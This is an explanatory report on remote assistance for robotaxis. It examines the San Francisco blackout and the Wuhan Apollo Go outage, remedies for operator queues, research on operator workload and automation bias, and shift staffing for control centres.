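A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The first traffic signals failed around noon. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

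Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also asks an operator to confirm that it can go, and waits until someone answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post it published three days after the blackout.

This worked for about five hours. Around 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which made the congestion worse. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company has not said how many of those crossings needed an operator.

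Meanwhile, city dispatchers called Waymo's phone line for emergency services 31 times. Mary Ellen Carroll, the director of the city's Department of Emergency Management, gave that figure to city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026, The Voice of San Francisco reported. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the emergency line, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). This may be because members of the Event Response Team serve both the cars and the police. The summary also lists at least three Waymo cars that got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

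At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. It attributed the decision to the city's advice to stay off the streets. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called a Waymo chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, according to a press report reposted by LightSource. Waymo had been recalling some cars since about 3 p.m. because its own facilities were also losing power. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still out.

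Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during the blackout. Only 829 cars were there, so many must have stopped more than once. KQED and SFCTA both mistakenly describe the stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis, while ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* correctly calls them stoppages. The count also includes stops with ordinary causes, such as traffic jams. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch just over 60 cars.

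A shortage of operators does not fully explain the delays. Suppose Waymo had 70 operators on duty, the number it reported two months later, and each request took 30 seconds. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and every operator had been free, the last car would have had its answer in about six minutes. The surge was still going on 55 minutes after it began, when Waymo suspended service. Cars may have asked again at every dark junction, or operators may have needed much longer than usual to understand a chaotic street at night.

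Poor connectivity may have contributed too. A Waymo spokesperson wrote that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to the report reposted by LightSource. Before Waymo gave an explanation, the law professor Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* about three possible causes: a loss of wireless service, cars that rejected every suggestion, and poor methods for sorting and assigning requests. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who helps the car at the back of such a line can't get it moving until someone has moved the car at the front.

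Waymo has since changed its software so that it can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also sets off an internal alert so staff can respond sooner.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Other drivers rear-ended some of the cars. Nobody was injured, and the doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside because of the traffic around them.

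In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026) that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours when his robotaxi stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service didn't answer. After half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency button got a response.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one passenger who waited ten minutes for staff who were due in five, according to the car's screen. The passenger then pressed the emergency button, got through in a little over ten seconds, and got out. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes another who pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

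The police said they suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's back-end systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud and that this triggered their minimal risk manoeuvre, a stop in the road. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily.

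If the commentary is right, more operators could not have restarted the cars in Wuhan, because the cars could not be reached. In San Francisco the cars were waiting for operators who answered too slowly, so more operators or fewer questions would have shortened the delays. The timing fits this explanation, since the Wuhan cars seem to have stopped at about the same time, while Waymo's service coped for hours before its queue grew.

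A system failure can still leave a centre short of staff. If a hundred cars stop, up to a hundred frightened passengers may call at once, and staff may have to check each car before it can drive on. The unanswered calls in Wuhan suggest that Baidu had too few people for this extra work, or that the fault had also affected the phone system.

Baidu suspended its service across the city on 1 April. The next day the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings. Later that month China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which prevented companies from adding cars, starting trials or entering new cities, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* adds that Reuters could not verify this. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving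 permits after Baidu outage* (2026), it was at least the second time regulators had paused permits after an incident involving Baidu.

In early August, passengers could again call Apollo Go cars in three of Wuhan's outer districts. FintecDaily described the restart as a small trial on simple suburban roads and reported that users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

### If every car in a city stops

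Goodall considered a larger version of the problem, in which a government stops all automated cars. In 2013 the authorities in Boston asked residents to stay indoors for 16 hours while police searched for one of the marathon bombers. If most cars drove themselves, a government could enforce a similar lockdown by jamming their wireless links, marking roads as closed on their digital maps, or putting out traffic cones. A single cone placed on the bonnet has already immobilised a driverless car.

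Passengers in cars without steering wheels would then depend on remote operators, who are too few to drive every car in even one city. If a five-minute answer were enough to get each car moving, the roughly 5,600 people Goodall estimates would be on duty nationwide during the day could help Boston's 147,000 vehicles in a little over two hours, as long as no cars elsewhere needed them.

In a deliberate lockdown, though, extra operators might make no difference. Goodall points out that the companies might refuse to help and the government might block the connections operators need.

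### What would shorten the queue

The table uses the 1,000-vehicle example to show roughly how much each remedy could achieve. It gives the queue 15 minutes after requests per vehicle double, leaving out the small correction for stuck vehicles that send no new requests.

| Remedy | Vehicles waiting after 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| None (20 operators) | 200 |
| 39 operators on duty throughout | Almost none |
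| 20 extra operators log on after five minutes | None, after a peak of 67 |
| Operators answer the most urgent tenth first | 200, almost none of them urgent |
| One message to all cars prevents half the extra requests | 75 |
| A quarter of the fleet is off the road from the start | 75 |

Keeping 39 operators on duty at all times would cost about 57 cents more per vehicle-hour at the $30 wage assumed earlier. A company with high fares could afford that, but most of the extra people would have nothing to do on most days. Calling in reserves is cheaper, but they have to log on quickly because the queue grows until they do. If the 20 extra operators logged on after 15 minutes instead of five, they would face a queue of 200 vehicles and need another half hour to clear it.

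At the hearing, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that the company analyses demand in detail and has "dynamic systems" for raising the number of operators to match it. Those systems did not prevent the December backlog. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said that the company had since improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added.

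Ranking requests doesn't shorten the average wait, but it lets operators help the most harmful cases first. In the example, 20 of the 200 waiting vehicles might be blocking a tram or an ambulance. Operators could help all 20 in about a minute, while the others waited slightly longer. SFCTA reports that Waymo told the supervisors it now has a triage system of this kind.

It is hard to tell which vehicles need help most urgently. A car stopped at a dark junction may not detect that a fire crew has been trying to get past for ten minutes. The crew knows this, but in San Francisco its dispatchers were on hold. The emergency line therefore needs its own staff, who stay on it when vehicle requests surge. KQED reports that a California law has required companies since July 2026 to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

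In a blackout, most of the cars are unsure about the same fact, so one answer can serve many of them, as with Waymo's regional marking. The marking can't settle what differs from one junction to the next, such as whether a police officer is directing traffic, so some requests will remain. A wrong regional setting would also affect every car in the area, whereas the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin affected one. Goodall's digital road closures also rely on changing a whole fleet's behaviour with one entry.

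Designing cars to ask for help less often may be the most effective remedy, because fewer requests would join the queue. Waymo now wants its cars to cross junctions more decisively when the traffic signals are out, but this means operators no longer catch the occasional case in which a car is wrong to go. Waymo has not published how often its operators answered "no" at these junctions, which would show how much protection the checks gave.

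Cars also do less damage if they wait somewhere safe. According to Smith, a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in Level 3. Smith has been asking for four years for J3016 to include a minimum standard in its definition of the minimal risk condition. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would similarly require a car to cope by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the 100-day commentary. A car that met this standard might still have stopped in Wuhan, but it should have stopped at the side of the road.

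Zoox says it can limit the number of its cars on the road. This resembles how air traffic managers hold planes on the ground when an airport is congested. In the example, 600 cars that each ask for help twice an hour would overwhelm the 20 operators, so the company would have to withdraw more than 400 of its cars. It would have to start early, because a car returning to a depot crosses the same dark junctions as a car with a passenger. If the company had waited 55 minutes, as Waymo did in December, about a third of its cars would already have been stuck.

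Withdrawing the cars in an emergency also takes away people's transport. That mattered less in San Francisco, where the city had asked residents to stay at home, than it would in an evacuation.

Some cars will always need a person on site. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks made 62 retrievals during the blackout, and first responders moved two cars. If ten crews had shared the 62 retrievals at 45 minutes each, the work would have taken more than four and a half hours, on streets that were already jammed. Waymo and the city agree that first responders should not be moving stalled cars.

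These remedies all depend on preparation, and power cuts are common enough to prepare for. Mary Cummings, whose work on drones produced the corrected fan-out formula, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), "This is not an edge case." In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman called the December failure one of operational management. He wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials. The city's emergency and fire departments also want their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, which would keep cars away from a fire before they need to ask for help. Cooper would not commit to the direct feed at the March hearing.

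## Mental workload and attention at the desk

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's operators could not keep up with requests from its vehicles. On a quiet night, the same operators may wait minutes for a request. Overload and long waits both make mistakes more likely, but staffing formulas account for neither effect because they treat an operator as either busy or free.

An operator who answers requests has to build situation awareness from nothing each time, because each request shows a different street, perhaps in a different city. In the example centre with 20 operators and 1,000 vehicles, each operator does this 50 times an hour, with an average gap of 12 seconds between requests. An operator who monitors vehicles instead sees nearly all of them driving normally nearly all of the time, and has to notice the one that isn't.

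### Overload, underload, watching and switching

Overload begins when a task demands more attention than a person can give. People then slow down, drop parts of the task, or stop noticing things outside it. In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked 192 people to watch a short video and count the passes in a ball game. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked among the players, and 46 per cent of viewers did not notice. The share was 36 per cent among viewers with an easy count and 55 per cent among those who had to keep two counts at once. An operator who is busy drawing a path round a parked van could miss a pedestrian in the same way.

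Underload occurs when a task demands so little that attention drifts or turns to something else. In 2014, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled the results of driving experiments. Drivers rated their workload at about 44 out of 100 when they drove themselves and 23 when a highly automated car drove. In the automated car they also completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen. The phone bans at Waymo and May Mobility guard against this use of spare attention. Air traffic controllers report missing sights and sounds when their workload is high and mind-wandering when it is low, according to a survey cited by Walocha, Schrank and colleagues (2025) in *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance*.

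Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, declines over a watch even in a rested person. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, showed this in 1948 in research on wartime radar operators. People sat alone for two hours watching a clock hand that moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each half-hour after that.

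This decline is different from underload. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews pointed out in 2008 that people who do this kind of monitoring rate it as demanding and stressful. An operator monitoring ten uneventful vehicles may therefore be working hard and still getting worse at the task. Fatigue from long hours or a night shift adds to the problem.

Switching between tasks itself slows people down. Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell (1995) showed people a letter and a digit together and had them alternate between classifying the letter and the digit. Responses took roughly a fifth of a second longer just after a switch. Giving people more than a second to prepare reduced the delay but did not remove it.

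A fifth of a second hardly matters to an operator, since fifty switches an hour would add up to about ten seconds. But the people in that experiment already knew both tasks, whereas an operator has to learn a new street with each switch.

### Building a picture from video

Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) measured how long it takes to grasp a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road that lasted 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and estimate their speeds. Their plans were better after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

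If an operator in the example centre needs ten seconds to take in each scene, that takes up a sixth of the one-minute handling time and more than eight minutes of every hour. An operator can answer faster when only telling whether an object is an empty bag, but not when judging whether a gap in oncoming traffic is large enough, which is a good reason to leave judging gaps to the car.

A remote operator also gets less sensory information than a driver in the car. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that researchers should not simply apply findings about ordinary drivers to remote operators, who see a limited view on a flat screen with fewer cues to depth. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, add that a remote driver can't feel the slope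 of the road or the car's speed, and suggest that tests of situation awareness should ask about both.

Mutzenich's group then studied what people notice in such video. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), ten British drivers used their own computers to watch eight recordings from a moving car. The recordings covered motorways, other main roads, country lanes and residential streets, and half included a rear view. When each recording stopped, the drivers described aloud what was happening and what would happen next.

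The usual method stops a simulation and asks fixed questions, such as where the nearest car is. Mutzenich and colleagues thought this could miss things people noticed but were not asked about. They used the transcripts to build a classification of what viewers reported. They also found that viewers mixed descriptions of the present with predictions, which counts against the common idea that people first perceive a scene, then understand it, and only then predict what will happen next.

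Ten people's descriptions of silent clips can show what kinds of things viewers mention but not how often operators misread a scene, and none of the viewers had to help a car. Still, the finding is relevant to how requests should be designed. An operator asked whether a van is parked may already be judging whether it is about to leave, and a yes-or-no reply leaves out that judgement.

### How researchers measure workload

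The most common measure of mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those that mattered most to the person. Studies use different scales, so a score of 9 in one may not mean the same as a 9 in another. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) proposes a version for people in Level 3 cars, on the grounds that existing tools leave out some of what affects workload in an automated vehicle.

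The index relies on people's own judgement, and they can't fill it in while they work. Giving them a secondary task, such as a memory exercise, alongside the main job measures spare capacity more directly, because their errors in the exercise show how much attention the job leaves over. Researchers can also use the exercise to make the main job harder. Body signals have the advantage that researchers can record them continuously. Mental effort tends to widen the pupils, make the palms sweat and speed up the heart.

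Walocha and colleagues tested these signals at the DLR assistance desk. Their data came from the experiment that Schrank and colleagues had used to evaluate the desk, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They analysed the 37 participants with complete sensor data. While participants helped a vehicle, they heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that. Four cameras tracked their eyes, and sensors on the palm and chest recorded sweat and heartbeat.

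On a scale from 1 to 21, participants rated their workload at 6.6 without the memory task, 8.9 with the easier version and 10.5 with the harder one. Schrank and colleagues found that workload also depended on the type of request. It was low when participants cleared a manoeuvre that the vehicle had proposed, and higher when they drew waypoints or chose a route.

Participants took 43.9 seconds on average to solve a problem without the memory task, 47.5 seconds with the harder version and, oddly, 40.8 seconds with the easier one. Everyone had first solved the problems without the memory task, so practice probably hid part of the slowdown it caused.

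Only two of the eight eye and body measures differed reliably between the conditions. Skin conductance rose, and average pupil diameter increased from 3.09 to 3.20 millimetres. Heart rate also rose slightly, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of measures tested. Blinking and eyelid opening, which usually indicate fatigue, did not change, perhaps because the experiment was too short.

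Walocha and colleagues trained software on the two reliable signals to recognise workload in people whose data it had not seen before. It picked the right level out of three 58 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It was right 77 per cent of the time when separating any memory task from none, but always answering "loaded" would have scored 67 per cent, because two-thirds of the data came from the memory conditions. The software also misclassified about a third of the calm data as loaded.

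Walocha and colleagues hope that such software will eventually adjust the workload at each desk automatically, for instance by passing requests to a colleague. At this error rate, it would often take work away from people who were coping well. A supervisor can already see how long each operator has gone without a pause, which may be a more useful warning.

### Several requests at once

Experiments that vary the number of vehicles mainly test the arrangement in which each operator looks after a particular group of them. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, simulated cars approaching roadworks on a three-lane road at about 120 km/h. One to four cars asked for help at once, and the participant had two minutes to guide them all through. The software could present up to seven requests, but pilot tests had shown that four were already very demanding.

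The 23 participants, aged 18 to 28, had no experience of remote control. They guided the cars by picking one of several paths that the software suggested, clicking points on the road, or drawing a line with the mouse. They could control only one car at a time, though they could watch a second.

| Cars asking for help at once | Workload rating (20-point scale) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 8.9 |
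| 4 | 9.5 |

Workload rose by less than the number of cars, but participants also left more requests unresolved and cars waited longer, so the smaller rise does not show that they coped. The method of guiding the cars affected workload about as much as the number of cars did. Workload ratings averaged 6.1 when participants picked a suggested path, 8.0 when they clicked points and 9.7 when they drew lines. With four cars, participants fell furthest behind when drawing lines.

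Eye tracking showed that participants with more than one car spent a little over 60 per cent of their viewing time on the car they were guiding, about 30 per cent on the second video and only a few per cent on the list of waiting requests. A centre therefore can't rely on a busy operator to spot an urgent case in a list, and the software or a supervisor has to draw attention to it.

Participants in the study by Colley and colleagues preferred handling one request at a time. On the satisfaction scale, where lower is better, one request scored −0.86 and two scored 0.47. Colley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people were most satisfied with two requests at once, and they use this to narrow their suggested range of one to three.

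At Waymo, software assigns each request to an operator who is free, so an operator should rarely face two cars at once. Overload there would instead mean handling one request after another without a pause. Colley's experiment can't show the effect of doing that for an hour, because nobody in it worked for longer than two minutes at a stretch.

Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier project, HAVOC, in which 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and stepped in on five occasions, twice by driving with a wheel and pedals. They mainly complained that they lacked information, such as an all-round view, and did not know when the truck could take over again.

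### Watching for hazards

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared watching a car with watching a drone. Eighteen postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University in England sat in front of three large monitors. The simulated vehicle moved by itself for about ten seconds, then a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants then reported how many other vehicles they had seen, where they came from and in what order.

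Participants used only the screens in some trials, the screens and a vest in others, and only the vest in a third set. The vest had 40 small vibrating motors that signalled the direction of each approaching vehicle. After every trial, participants rated their workload and their awareness of the situation.

Participants rated the drone as more work than the car and rated their awareness lower with the drone. Threats to the drone could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions around the car. The vest raised awareness ratings without adding to workload. The average awareness score rose from 21.3 with screens alone to 23.7 with the vest alone for the car, and from 16.0 to 21.5 for the drone.

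These are ratings of how well people felt they understood the scene, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ratings tracked confidence more closely than knowledge. They did not analyse whether the participants' reports were correct. The vest also relied on a simulator that supplied the exact location of every threat. A real vest could signal only what the car's sensors had detected, and operators often get involved because those detections are uncertain. The results may be useful for designing alerts, but they provide little evidence about long watches, since a tone announced each hazard after a few seconds.

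### Do requests solve the monitoring problem?

The argument for having operators only respond to requests, as Waymo does, is that nobody has to stay alert for a rare event, which avoids the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured.

A request alerts the operator that a car needs attention and identifies which one. With remote assistance, the car has usually stopped by then. Hans and Walter count this as a drawback because the stop can disrupt traffic, but it gives the operator time to look. Participants in the DLR study took only seconds to accept a request and reported a low to medium workload, though most had never done the job before.

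Shi and colleagues require an operator to keep watching after giving advice if the car leaves its design conditions, but consider this voluntary within those conditions. Even when it is required, the watch is short and the operator knows what to look for. In Mackworth's test, most of the decline in detection came between the first half-hour and the second, and a car needs far less time than that to get round a van.

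However, the arrangement does not address Koopman's concern about vehicles that are in difficulty but do not request help. Mackworth's results show that a bored person would also miss some of these vehicles, but would probably catch others.

Operators can still be underloaded. Those in the example centre are busy 83 per cent of the time, so their attention has little chance to drift. But in a new service with three vehicles per operator, if each vehicle sends one request an hour, the operator works for three minutes and waits for 57. The operator may not be paying attention when a request arrives.

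Operators can also face time pressure because a safely stopped car may be blocking a bus and, in a busy hour, they know that other cars are waiting. Waymo and Motional add to this by judging operators partly on speed. Waymo measures correctness too, which should help, but a supervisor sees a slow answer at once, whereas a wrong one may be noticed only if somebody checks it.

Operators also miss how a scene developed before they joined it. Someone who sees a bus at the kerb does not know whether it has just pulled in or has been parked all morning. The workstation could replay the last ten seconds before showing the live picture. In the example centre, this would raise the handling time from 60 to 70 seconds and the operators' occupancy from 83 to 97 per cent, so the company would have to hire more people. Offering the replay only when the answer depends on what has just happened would cost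 less.

### Approving by habit

If a vehicle's proposals are nearly always right, an operator may start to approve them without really checking. Operators at Motional and May Mobility can approve a plan that the vehicle has made. In Colley's experiment, picking from suggested paths was the easiest method and the one participants liked best. Because approving or picking a suggestion takes the least effort, it is also the easiest kind of help to give without thinking.

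Laboratory work suggests that the risk is serious. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Mosier and others found similar errors among professional airline pilots.

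Rare errors are also easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

If the 1,000 vehicles in the example each sent one plan an hour for approval, and one plan in a hundred were wrong, operators would receive ten wrong plans an hour. Operators who missed 7 per cent of these would let through fewer than one an hour, while those who missed 30 per cent would let through three. The driving system's checks should stop some of them, but are less likely to catch a plan based on the system's own mistake. Better software could make operators worse at checking, because they would see fewer errors and expect them less.

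The experiments on remote assistance do not show how often a person would approve a bad plan, because neither included a case where the right answer was to reject every plan. Colley's software always offered at least one suitable path, though Colley and colleagues acknowledge that a real system might not. The DLR participants who dealt with the puddle had to assess the scene and clear the vehicle, and the right answer was always to let it continue.

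Habit might explain the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, but the published facts do not settle this. The car asked a question rather than proposing a plan, but an operator could still have got used to answering "No" if most such questions concerned buses with their signals off. Waymo has not published how often the right answer is "Yes".

Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert to rare targets and shows how many weapons they miss. A centre could test its operators in the same way, using recorded scenes whose right answer is known. If 2 per cent of the requests in the example were tests, they would take up 20 minutes of work an hour, or a third of one operator's time. The results would also give the company an error rate for each kind of request.

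Another remedy is to have two people answer the few questions where a mistake could kill someone. If each independently missed 30 per cent of the errors, only 9 per cent would get past both. The real gain would be smaller, because the same poor picture can mislead both people.

### What students and simulators can show

None of these experiments on road vehicles used working remote operators, and all of them were short.

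| Experiment | Participants | Longest stretch of work |
|---|---|---|
| Walocha and colleagues | 37 people aged 22 to 31 with technical qualifications | Three-minute blocks |
| Colley and colleagues | 23 people aged 18 to 28 | Two minutes |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 students and researchers aged 24 to 35 | About ten seconds, then a hazard |
| Mutzenich and colleagues | 10 licensed drivers | Single video clips |

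Comparisons within one experiment probably carry over best to trained operators. Each participant tried every condition, so differences in skill between people can't explain why four requests were harder than one, or why drawing a path took more effort than choosing one. Trained operators would probably find all of these tasks easier, but there is no obvious reason for the order of difficulty to reverse.

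The absolute numbers are much less reliable. Colley and colleagues describe their data as a best case because the participants were young, fresh and working with ideal video, so the results do not show that three cars are manageable on a real shift. However, an operator who has handled thousands of requests will need less time than a student who has just learned the controls. These studies do not show whether the effect of practice is larger than the effect of the ideal conditions.

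Experience does not necessarily stop operators from approving proposals by habit, and may even cause it. An operator who has seen 10,000 good proposals has a reason to trust the next one, while a student seeing one for the first time does not. Experiments too short for participants to form the habit will tend to understate the danger.

Companies could answer many of these questions from the logs they already keep. Waymo, for example, could compare error rates after a long idle spell with those after 20 requests in a row, or check whether operators who have just approved 50 plans are more likely to approve a bad one. Outside researchers would need only the timing of requests and the share of wrong answers, not video.

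## Shifts, breaks and fatigue

The remote-assistance experiments tested people for a few minutes at a time, but real operators work for eight to twelve hours, some of them at night because robotaxis and driverless trucks run around the clock. *A Preliminary Review of Fatigue Among Rail Staff* uses the British rail regulator's definition of fatigue as weariness that "can result from prolonged working, heavy workload, insufficient rest, and inadequate sleep", and separates task-related fatigue, which comes from the work and its length, from sleep-related fatigue. A break can relieve task-related fatigue, but an operator who slept for four hours before a night shift will still be short of sleep after the break.

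### From desks to people

The earlier estimate of 294 people for Waymo's 70 desks does not allow for holidays, illness, training or breaks. The table adds an illustrative allowance for each. Tesla gives its operators an hour of breaks in a typical shift and May Mobility gives 80 minutes, but Waymo did not disclose how long its breaks are. None of the companies that replied to Markey disclosed their allowances for leave and sickness.

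| Allowance added | Hours at the desk per person per year | People for 70 desks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,080 | 294 |
| 25 days of leave and public holidays | 1,880 | 325 |
| 8 days of sickness | 1,816 | 337 |
| 7 days of training | 1,760 | 347 |
| One hour of breaks in each eight-hour shift | 1,540 | 397 |

The total of 397 is 35 per cent higher than the simple calculation gives and equals 5.7 people per desk. If one post in ten were vacant or held by a trainee who could not yet work alone, the company would need about 440 posts.

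With 397 operators, Waymo's 3,000 cars in February come to about eight per operator employed, rather than ten. At the $30 wage assumed earlier, paying operators for leave, training and breaks raises their cost from 88 cents a trip to $1.19.

The last row of the table applies only if Waymo's 70 operators on duty were all at their desks. If the count included operators on break, 347 would be enough. The number on duty probably varies around 70, because Waymo plans its staffing by time of day.

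Some control rooms employ more people per desk than this. *Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* (Crestelo Moreno, Soto-López and colleagues, 2023) studied two Spanish centres that monitor ship traffic and coordinate rescues at sea. Each centre keeps two operators on watch at all times and employs 14, including reserves, or seven per desk. At that rate Waymo would need 490. But a large centre can manage with a proportionally smaller reserve, since one absence removes half of a two-person watch and only a seventieth of Waymo's.

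A company that opens its own centre in a new city needs about ten staff to keep two people on every shift, covering each other's breaks, even if its first cars rarely need help.

### Fitting shifts to demand

A centre needs more people at some hours than at others. Suppose the 1,000-vehicle fleet sends 1,000 requests an hour in the evening and fewer at other times. The Erlang C formula gives the number of operators needed in each hour to keep the mean wait at about seven seconds or less.

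| Period | Requests an hour | Operators on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. to midnight | 1,000 | 20 |
| Midnight to 8 a.m. | 250 | 7 |
| 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 500 | 11 |

This schedule uses 304 operator-hours a day, compared with 480 for keeping 20 people on duty throughout.

The saving is this large only because the periods in the example happen to match eight-hour shifts. If the peak ran from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., the nine extra operators would still work full shifts, and the company would pay for 72 hours when it needed only 36. Staggered starts help cover the rest of the day, since a group that starts at 6 p.m. can work both the end of the evening rush and the late-night peak.

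Schedules that follow demand closely tend to disrupt sleep. Demand varies by day of the week, so the cheapest schedule also varies people's starting times. Someone who finishes at midnight and starts again at 8 a.m. has eight hours to travel home, eat, sleep and travel back. Canadian railway rules, which also cover people who operate locomotives by remote control, require 12 hours' rest at home between shifts, according to *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*. A robotaxi company that adopted the same limit would have to hire more people or accept longer waits at peak times.

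Permanent shifts are easier on sleep but leave more people idle. A company can limit the idle time by staggering the fixed starting times and having the largest group start in the afternoon.

### The shift patterns of four companies

Markey asked all seven companies how long their operators work. Interiano and representatives of three other companies described four different patterns.

| Company | Length of shift | Time at the desk | Breaks | Days |
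|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Not given | Lunch and others, lengths not given | Four on and three off, then three on and four off |
| Waymo | 9 hours | Not given | Operators can log out when tired | Not given |
| Tesla | About 8.5 hours | 7.5 hours | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch | At most five in a row |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes | 6 hours 55 minutes | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch | Not given |

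Motional did not give working hours. Nuro and Zoox described only general measures against fatigue, such as regular breaks at Zoox. None of the five findings in the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concerns working hours.

Aurora's pattern is the simplest to staff. Each person works an average of 3.5 shifts a week, or 42 hours including breaks, so four people can cover one desk for all 168 hours of the week, apart from breaks and absences. Two equal shifts a day suit a steady workload, but a company with an evening peak would have too many people outside the peak or too few during it.

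McNamara gave 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. as examples of Waymo's shifts. Each shift overlaps the next by an hour, which gives people time to hand over. Some of Waymo's operators also work staggered shifts.

May Mobility gives its shift length as 7 hours 45 minutes, but most of its operators work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., which is half an hour longer. The stated length therefore appears to exclude lunch. Subtracting five ten-minute breaks from it gives the 6 hours 55 minutes of active work that the company reports. The stated length is not directly comparable with Waymo's nine hours, which cover the whole time from start to finish.

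### Eight hours or twelve

The evidence on long shifts comes mostly from other jobs, particularly nursing, and the studies usually measure injuries to workers or errors with patients. This evidence can show whether a shift pattern is likely to tire people, but nobody has published a measurement of how remote operators' shifts affect vehicle safety.

*Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* (Matre, Skogstad and colleagues, 2021) pooled research on accidents, near-accidents, errors and injuries at work. In the more reliable studies, working more than eight hours a day did not raise the risk. Three of these studies found that working 12 hours or more raised it by 24 per cent compared with eight hours or less (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 40 per cent). When Matre and colleagues added five weaker studies, the estimate stayed at 24 per cent but the interval widened to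 include no effect. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low. They also defined the long-shift group inconsistently, as both "≥12" and ">12" hours, so it is unclear whether it includes shifts of exactly 12 hours, the length Aurora uses.

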